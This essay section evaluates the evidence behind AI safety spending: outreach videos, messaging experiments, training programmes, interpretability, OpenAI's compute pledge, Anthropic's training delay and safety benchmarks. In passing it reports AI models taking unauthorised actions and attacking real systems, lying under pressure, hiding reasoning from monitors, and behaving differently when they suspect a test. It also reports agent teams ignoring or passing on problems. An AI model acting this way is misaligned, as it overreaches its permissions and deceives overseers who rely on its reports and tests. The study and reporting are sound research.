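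In 2026 the company FutureSearch instead ran its AI forecaster on 18 open funding proposals. For each, it asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a publicly documented action that required real commitment and relied on the project's new work. For the advocacy group ControlAI, a member of parliament would have to sign a campaign statement. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, a leading AI company or a government institute would have to report using those tools in an official evaluation. Citations and social media attention didn't count.

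The forecaster answered each question three times, assuming no donation, part of the requested amount, and the full amount. This is a good way to estimate what a donation would change, because the no-donation forecast accounts for other donors stepping in. For one journalism project, the forecaster put the chance that two official government proceedings would cite its work at 78% with no donation, 79% with $50,000, and 81% with $171,000. The full donation would therefore add 3 percentage points, which amounts to paying $5.7 million for each extra success of that kind.

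A difference of 3 points may well be smaller than the forecaster's error. The forecaster read an average of 39 pages per proposal and contacted no applicants. By 2029 anyone will be able to check which outcomes happened, but nobody will be able to check the differences between funding levels directly, because each project will have received only one amount. FutureSearch left out projects that mainly raise awareness because its question didn't suit them.

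### Minutes of attention per dollar

Awareness is what Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to measure. Abramovitch is one of Manifund's regrantors and did most of the analysis. Chen wrote that videos had been among Manifund's most popular projects and that he wanted better estimates of their impact. They scored each channel by a formula:

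quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × message fidelity × message alignment

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Abramovitch used creators' own data where he could get it, and otherwise assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The last three terms are judgements:

- *Audience quality* is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence or more relevant skills.
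- *Message fidelity* compares a minute of the video with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, whose AI safety explainers set the standard at 1.
- *Message alignment* runs from −1, for the opposite of what the evaluator wants viewers to hear, to 1.

Abramovitch then divided by the channel's cost, including unpaid work at a market salary, and subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from that cost.

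Abramovitch estimated that Miles's channel had 31.6 million viewer minutes and cost $100,000 a year for ten years, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave the audience a weight of 12 and the message the maximum rating, which raises the score to about 379.

Miles replied that his channel's actual total was 46.4 million minutes, and he estimated another 97.3 million for videos he had made with the channel Computerphile. A search of his grants suggested that he had received only about $300,000. These figures raise the score to about 5,700, or 15 times the original, with the weights unchanged. The new score is probably too high because it leaves out Computerphile's costs and the value of Miles's unpaid time, and because Computerphile's viewers might have watched something else useful instead.

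Another correction was almost as large. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI safety on TikTok, recalculated his result as 389 viewing minutes per dollar, up from 18. He first described both figures as quality-adjusted, but his later comments show that 18 was the figure before weighting. The actual viewing time was about ten times the estimate, and Trazzi counted only the four weeks covered by his grant, while Abramovitch counted 13 weeks of work. Counting all the weeks worked is better, since otherwise a creator could improve the score by working unpaid. With Trazzi's viewing time and Abramovitch's cost, the result is 160 minutes per dollar.

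The weights then matter even more than the data. Abramovitch gave the clips a combined weight of 0.1, which reduces 160 to 16. Trazzi first estimated that weight at 2.0, then halved it after another commenter objected. For Trazzi's longer YouTube videos, Abramovitch chose 0.2 and Trazzi chose 2.7. Neither has an obvious way to prove the other wrong, because no measured outcome shows how much a minute of a student's attention is worth compared with a minute of a lawmaker's.

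#### Is 150 to 300 minutes a good result?

Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising about 8. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $8 million and reaches 120 million Americans, which is also about 8 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen tripled that figure to 24 because the audience is American.

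Much of this gap comes from the weights. Miles's original figure is about four times the Super Bowl advertisement's before weighting and about 16 times after. Abramovitch suggested elsewhere in the discussion that income could justify a weight of 7 for the average American. That would raise the advertisement's score to about 53, though the channels would still score higher. However, the advertisement's figure leaves out production costs and assumes that a 30-second slot explains AI risk as well, minute for minute, as Miles's videos do.

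Miles's weight of 12 came from asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. They all named him first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch met most of the 50 at Mox, a community space in San Francisco, and at a regular social event. They are a good sample of the people the videos influenced, but not of everyone who watched, so their answers can't show how many viewers lost interest. If those three were the only recruits, though there were surely more, each would have cost between $100,000 and $333,000.

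Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a call for 20 people to spend three paid months making videos, soon used the estimates to promote the project. It said that each dollar yields about 120 viewer minutes and called this "remarkable efficiency". The figure is an average for channels that were already well known enough for Abramovitch to find, and it omits channels that failed early. New creators will probably do worse. Abramovitch had warned that he was measuring past averages and that his results should not cause large shifts in funding.

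Other funders have also paid for more content. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. This requirement guarantees a quantity of videos, which is an even less direct measure of reduced risk than viewing time.

### From watching to acting

The choice of proxy can reverse a ranking. Michael Dickens, another commenter, ranked the same channels by views per dollar instead of minutes. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, compared with 36 for 80,000 Hours' channel AI in Context and 7 for Miles. Dickens thought a viewer's first minute on a topic matters far more than the hundredth. Abramovitch replied that nobody changes career because of a one-minute clip. Both could be right, since short clips may introduce people to a subject and longer videos may later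 persuade them to take it seriously.

If a video is meant to prompt action, counting actions seems better than arguing about minutes watched. In May 2025 a small YouTube channel called Siliconversations released a video made to get viewers to email their representatives. According to Trazzi, it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A more polished video by Rational Animations, made with ControlAI, had about 18 times as many views. Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it produced far fewer emails, which would put its rate below 0.15 per 100 views.

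This comparison suggests that a clear request matters more than production quality, which fits the finding about precise demands in the study of homeless organisations. But the two channels have different audiences, and viewers of the smaller one may have been unusually willing to write. Emails are also still a proxy, and two thousand of them spread across hundreds of offices might come to only a handful per office.

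The Existential Risk Observatory, which publicises AI risk mostly through newspapers and magazines, tried to measure changes in belief through surveys. Its founder reported that an average of 22% of respondents changed their minds about whether AI threatens human existence and kept their new view. Applying that rate to the estimated readership of its articles gives about 1.8 million people. The founder admitted that the readership figures, which rely mostly on circulation, may be too high. The 22% may also be too high, because people read an article more attentively in a survey than in a newspaper.

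80,000 Hours was more open than most about what it did not know. At the end of 2025, it published a review of its first two AI in Context videos. The first was about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and the second was about Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok. Before release, the team expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views.

| | *AI 2027* video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
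| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between 1/3 and 1/300 as much as an hour reading the charity's website. For the first video, the equivalent of an hour's reading therefore cost between 33 cents and $33. 80,000 Hours said that even the worst case compared well with other programmes it considers worthwhile. That comparison is reassuring if an hour of reading is valuable, which the calculation assumes.

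The team credited its success partly to a cinematic look, a charming presenter and an emotional ending. It had no good data on who was watching or whether they did anything differently, and it was not yet sure what it wanted viewers to do. When a reader pressed them on this, a team member agreed that they didn't know how much impact they were having. Given this uncertainty, an estimate with a hundredfold range is honest, and more useful to a funder than a precise figure based on an unstated guess.

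### Experiments on AI risk messages

Randomised experiments can at least show whether a message changes what people believe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest, three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in early and mid-2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

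Participants who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The increases were between 3% and 7% of each scale's range.

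Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, as some critics fear. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

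The experiments have a proper comparison group, so they are much better evidence than viewing time. But they report no later follow-up, so it is unclear how long the change lasted. Reading five headlines is also a weaker intervention than watching a campaign film. The researchers recorded whether some participants signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their published analysis covers only beliefs.

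#### Before-and-after surveys

Studies without a control group can make a message look much more powerful. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Those percentages sound more impressive than a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but participants were reporting their own change of mind just after reading material whose purpose was obvious, and many could have ticked "more concerned" after a very small change.

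*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 how large the risk was and how much priority it deserved, before and after the event. This is better than asking people afterwards whether they have changed their minds, but they may still give the answers they think the organisers want. Attendees are also probably more interested in the subject than most people, so the survey can't show how the same talk would affect anyone else.

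#### Which danger should a campaign talk about?

Some campaigners have concluded that they should say less about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, while existential risk had the lowest average score, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

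Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this result to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things that could happen to them. One of the weakest messages the researchers tested was a vivid first-person line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Plain statements of a risk to jobs or children did better.

This method shows which messages people prefer, but it has no control group that saw no message, and it does not measure changes in belief or behaviour. A parent may pick the message about children because they already worry about that danger, and so learn nothing from it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw them as a reason for political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Hoes and Gilardi's results show that messages about extinction can change some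 minds. Such a message could be the least popular and still change more minds than the others, because fewer people have thought about extinction.

A campaign might be able to combine present problems and future catastrophes in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages. One story in favour of safety rules worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophes. The break-in gave people a real event to picture, which campaigners did not have when Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test. Focus groups are useful for finding promising messages, but they are too small and artificial to show how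 many people a campaign would persuade.

None of this settles whether a frightening message works better than a hopeful one. The optimistic headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments praised AI's benefits rather than offering hope that people can prevent a disaster. A campaign could compare emotional force with plain argument by adapting the design of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. The texts included a leading researcher's summary of the case for concern, a vivid near-future scenario and a neutral news article about AI.

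*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) mainly tests whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, but one extra group read articles about severe, large-scale dangers. The researchers added this group to check that a single reading session could shift opinions enough for their survey to detect. This check is also worth copying, because without it a finding of no effect might only mean that the survey wasn't sensitive enough.

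The campaign in the earlier example could randomly assign people to watch its film, a dry explainer making the same claims, or an unrelated film. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.1, the campaign would need roughly 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found. It would need about 1,900 per group to detect a 0.1-point difference between the film and the explainer. It should survey everyone again a month later, and recruit extra people at the start because some will not reply. The experiment would cost far less than making the film, and would show whether the film's emotional appeal added anything to the argument.

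### Training programmes

The most ambitious public estimates for training are still those of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. In 2023 it published several models, including *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, that measure benefits in *quality-adjusted research years*. Each is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

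The Center's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, who graduate in two years and could then work for 58 more. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The programme would move those who do from an irrelevant research topic to a relevant one. The benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58, or 11.6 research years, which equals 58 research years per $1 million.

The full model further adjusts for the chance of each kind of career, then for students' ability and choice of topic, and finally for changes in productivity, people leaving the field and the lower value of later research. The table gives research years per $1 million after each step.

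| Programme | Cost and numbers only | Adding careers | Adding ability and topic | Adding discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |

The totals vary enormously, but the order of the four programmes never changes. The ranking depends on the same guesses as the totals, even though its stability makes it look more reliable. The Center valued research a year from now at 20% less than research today, so work done eight years from now counts for about a sixth as much. The student group would rank first with a much higher discount rate, because some of its members are already doctoral students, and would tie for last with a very low one.

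The model's counterfactual is its builders' own assumption. In the simple example, the whole benefit depends on assuming that none of the students would otherwise have worked on a relevant topic. If half of them would have, the benefit falls by half, and the model cannot determine which is true. The Center acknowledged this, calling its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and saying that most came from a brief moment of thought and were adjusted later. It had not discussed the Atlas figures with that programme's main organisers. It also gave a poor score to its own summer course, which it had already discontinued.

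Some results should have been rechecked. In a companion model of programmes for professionals, the Center credited a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference with 150 research years, or 29,000 per $1 million. The 150 years were more than three times the benefit it estimated for the $9 million Atlas Fellowship. An evening might change a few careers, but for the reasons Karnofsky gave, a funder should be especially quick to discount heavily an estimate this far above the others.

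Newer figures, such as MATS's count of alumni working in the field, record actual careers rather than estimates, but they still lack a comparison group. Because a selective programme ranks its applicants and turns some away, it could compare the people it only just admitted with those it only just rejected, who should be similar in ability and motivation. If 80% of the first group and 65% of the second had jobs in the field two years later, the programme would need about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which might mean combining several years of applicants. Drawing lots among the borderline candidates would be better, and would have almost no downside if the selectors can't tell them apart.

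The programme would have to keep track of the applicants it rejected, give them a reason to answer a survey, and ask what they did instead. A rejected applicant may have reached the same job through another training course, so the comparison would measure the programme's value over the alternatives, which is what a funder choosing between them wants to know.

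## Research visions and company pledges compared with their results

Funders can at least count a training programme's graduates. A research agenda may take ten years to produce anything comparable, and outsiders often can't see what a company does about safety. But researchers and companies make public promises, and some are specific enough to compare with what followed.

### An "MRI for AI"

Developers train AI models instead of writing their rules by hand, so even they can't say exactly why a model gives a particular answer. *Interpretability* research tries to find out by studying what happens inside the model. The best-known appeal for this work is Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. It described a future "MRI for AI", a scan with a good chance of revealing most of a model's faults, including any tendency to deceive people or seek power. Amodei said he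 would "bet strongly" on having one within 5 to 10 years, and his company, Anthropic, aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In the essay, Amodei tells a stirring story about a race between understanding AI and making it more powerful, but he also offers evidence. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. They had also traced how a model gets from "the state containing Dallas" to Texas and then to its capital, Austin. In an exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Amodei acknowledged that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, which would make 30 million about 3% of the total. He also acknowledged "a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

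A team at Google DeepMind had run into that gap a month earlier. It was studying the *sparse autoencoder*, the tool Anthropic had used to find its features. At each step of reading a prompt, a model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, *a*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of patterns:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a pattern that may correspond to a concept, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, so a person has only a few patterns to interpret at a time.

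Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using kinds of prompt that were absent from the detector's training data. They compared them with a *linear probe*, a simple tool that multiplies each number in *a* by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The probe learns its weights from examples labelled harmful or harmless. The sparse autoencoders did worse than the probes on the unfamiliar prompts, even though a detector based on the concept of harm might be expected to be harder to mislead with new wording. The probes also needed little computation, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

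Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no consistent advantage either. Several early results looked promising, but the gains disappeared whenever they searched hard for a good simple method to compare with. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they admitted, "we really wanted SAEs to win". Researchers who want a method to win have little reason to strengthen its rival, so a funder should ask who chose the comparison and how hard they tried to make it fair.

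The field could have run such tests earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, described spending much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on weak measures before asking whether they were useful. One common measure is how accurately the autoencoder can rebuild *a*. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how misleading this measure can be. On artificial data whose true features were known, three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

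#### What the agenda produced

Both teams have since changed direction. In December 2025 the DeepMind group announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly tried to understand models' mechanisms completely, but now favoured research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey wrote that a complete account had proved difficult and that there was urgent work to do, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning and investigators needed to know why some models had attacked real computer systems.

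The same research has also produced useful tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in plain English and another to rebuild the state from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have carried much of the information in the state. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents with the tool were also better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

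Training rewards these descriptions for helping to rebuild the internal state, whether or not they are true, so a plausible description can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods. According to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text now underlie monitors Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

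Whether this justifies the original agenda depends on what would have happened without it. Linear probes are older than sparse autoencoders and did not need them. But the translation tools came from a team that the larger ambition had helped to build, and one of the tools' lead developers, Subhash Kantamneni, had also led the sceptical study of sparse autoencoders. A more modest programme might have produced the same tools sooner, or might never have attracted the same people. Under hits-based giving, an agenda can miss its main goal and still be worth funding, but a funder should credit it only with tools that would not otherwise exist.

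It is also too early to say Amodei lost his bet, since the earliest date he gave for a full scan was 2030. Some researchers are more hopeful than before. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread the evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. In an early image model, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who wrote the essay and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls it a working hypothesis.

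Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. His interest shows that the grand aim can still attract powerful backers, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is right. A better test would be whether reading neurons directly beats a linear probe at a safety-relevant task.

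### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the same period.

This promise was far more specific than those in most mission narratives, and it concerned something the company could count. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, from interviews with people who knew the team's work, that the team's computing power had never come close to 20% and that leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. The promise was still ambiguous. Some of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained how to calculate the figure, which could have meant an equal amount each year, or very little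 at first and most of it in the fourth year.

The pledge also covered only computing power "secured up to that date", so OpenAI could have kept it while giving the team a shrinking share of its total. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, set aside 20, and then tripled its total every year, those 20 units would be about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Within days, ten months into the team's planned four years, OpenAI dissolved it and moved its remaining members to other groups.

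In OpenAI's defence, the pledge allowed for late delivery and its four years had barely begun, so nobody could yet prove that the company had broken it. OpenAI also said that it was spreading the work across its research teams, which can be a sensible way to organise safety. That August, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company", which was a different promise. "Safety efforts" could include filtering a chatbot's answers or testing a product before release, which OpenAI needed to do anyway, whereas the 2023 announcement was about a problem that its products did not yet pose. Leike also said that the team was short of computing power while it existed, and Kahn's sources agreed.

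The team's best-known experiment, published in December 2023, used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the training of the much stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. Although the weaker model made mistakes, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training method reinforced its own confident answers. The method worked much less well for learning which chatbot answers people prefer. The experiment opened a useful line of research, but the problem remains unsolved with seven months of the four years left.

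Computing power is an input, so if OpenAI had delivered all it promised, this would have shown that the company was serious, but not that the research reduced any risk. An input can still be a good thing to promise because outsiders can check it, provided that the company says what the percentage is a percentage of, when the team will get the computing power and who will confirm the figure. OpenAI said what its 20% was a percentage of, but it published no yearly schedule and named nobody to confirm the figure.

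### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He mentioned his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The story gives a strong reason to care about the benefits of AI and makes a plea for delay more striking, but it is not evidence of how much any particular delay would achieve.

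Two months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

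The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This estimate depends on the assumption that the training run waits while the company's other research and development continues. Researchers can keep running experiments with the help of existing AI models, so they start in January with better methods than they had in November. In the model, this recovers well over 90% of the lost time.

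Lifland was more impressed by another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to help develop its successors. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic will experiment with 14 days. Because the wait applies to each new model, its effects accumulate.

| Step | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
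| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are fairly short because researchers keep working with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In September, Amodei had written about what "an extra year or two" could do for safety, and both delays are much shorter than that.

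All these figures are medians of wide ranges. The estimate for the longer waiting period also depends on the wait starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, which Lifland called a generous assumption. He thought the estimate of 2 to 3 days was slightly too low. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so a small number suits its argument, though the reasoning behind it seems sound. A company that delays one step while continuing the others should expect to recover much of the lost time.

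#### Is the arrival date the right measure?

Anthropic said the delay was mainly for improving security and alignment. If engineers use the six weeks to make the model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities. An evaluator would want to know what Anthropic did with the time and whether it would have done the same without the delay.

Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions earlier in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that the reassigned teams had to meet certain security criteria before they could return. Outsiders could check such criteria if Anthropic published them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such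 pauses were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

It is also hard to know when the training would otherwise have started. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the true delay would be shorter than six weeks, or even zero. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That is some protection against a lie, but less against managers who had only a vague start date in mind and honestly remember it as November.

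#### Does the delay set a precedent?

Defenders of the delay can reply that its main effect will be on other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A delay that costs money is also a more credible signal than an essay, since a company that did not care about safety would be less willing to pay for it.

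The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is Amodei's recollection, and he has an obvious interest in believing it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked the hiring tactic but objected to the larger strategy, because leading by example requires Anthropic to stay near the front, which pushes its rivals to build powerful AI faster as well as more carefully. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He and Mowshowitz disagree about whether the improvement in safety outweighs this, and neither has measured it.

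The precedent's value also depends on what other companies copy. If every leading company postponed one training run by six weeks and changed nothing else, the AI Futures Project's reasoning suggests that dangerous capabilities would arrive only a few days later. The precedent would be much more valuable if it led to long waiting periods or to a law. Supporting the claim would require evidence that a rival had delayed a model without an incident of its own, and documents or staff who could confirm that Anthropic's example led to the delay.

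### A plausible remedy that didn't work

Researchers can't observe how 2026 would have gone without Anthropic's delay, but they can run the same software many times with and without a safety measure. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied why a team of AI agents can behave less safely than one agent working alone. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams did less checking and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

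Psychologists have long known of this tendency in people. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people were listening.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that letting agents criticise one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did group chats. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Mutual critique could fail if reviewers relied on each other. Four reviewers who each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fault would all miss it only about 6% of the time. But if each looked less carefully because three others were also looking, and noticed it only 10% of the time, they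 would all miss it 66% of the time, compared with 50% for one careful reviewer.

The experiment compared the remedies directly, so it is better evidence than a funder's impression of written proposals. Judging from proposals alone, a funder could easily have preferred mutual critique, which sounds rigorous and cooperative, to appointing a safety lead, which sounds bureaucratic. The results may not hold for every kind of task or for later models, but repeating the experiment on them would be fairly cheap. Few AI safety interventions are so easy to test, but when one is, a funder could reasonably insist on this kind of comparison.

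### Safety scores that rise with capability

An experiment can show that an intervention improves safety only if it measures safety well. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined many of the benchmarks researchers used to show progress in AI safety. Its title refers to the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as safety gains.

"Safetywashing" scored dozens of models on general capability, using tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, then compared the resulting ranking with each safety benchmark's ranking. Several well-known benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgements. A model that knows more will recognise more misconceptions, and one that reads better will understand more moral scenarios,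 even if it is no more honest or kind.

Even within a single topic, whether a safety benchmark tracked capability could depend on the measure used. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration that also rewards accuracy, closely tracked capability, but a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy did not. Other benchmarks, including some for bias and for resistance to users' attempts to get around safeguards, were also weakly linked to capability. More capable models generally got worse safety scores on tests of dangerous knowledge.

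A safety benchmark that correlates closely with capability can still be useful, since people are better off if a medical chatbot repeats fewer myths. But a project to raise the score may add little to what would have happened anyway. Suppose it raises a model's score by 10 points, but the next general-purpose model would have gained 8 of them without any safety work. The project has then added only 2 points, and even that advantage will probably disappear with the model after that. Ren and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to report how closely a new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and funders can ask applicants for the same figure.

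These results come from models that are now more than two years old, but later work has supported the main point. In 2025 Ren and another group of colleagues published MASK, a benchmark designed to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else, and counts a lie only if the model's statement contradicts its belief. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Many leading models that did well on older truthfulness tests lied readily under pressure.

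Some safety properties have since worsened as models improved. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A team that tested only final answers would see two better models and miss that they had become harder to supervise.

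A model's safety score can also rise without any change in its behaviour with ordinary users if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so, and testers found out only because they could translate its internal activity into words. Evaluators can check whether a score is misleading in this way by making tests look more like ordinary use and comparing the results with records of the model's behaviour after release.
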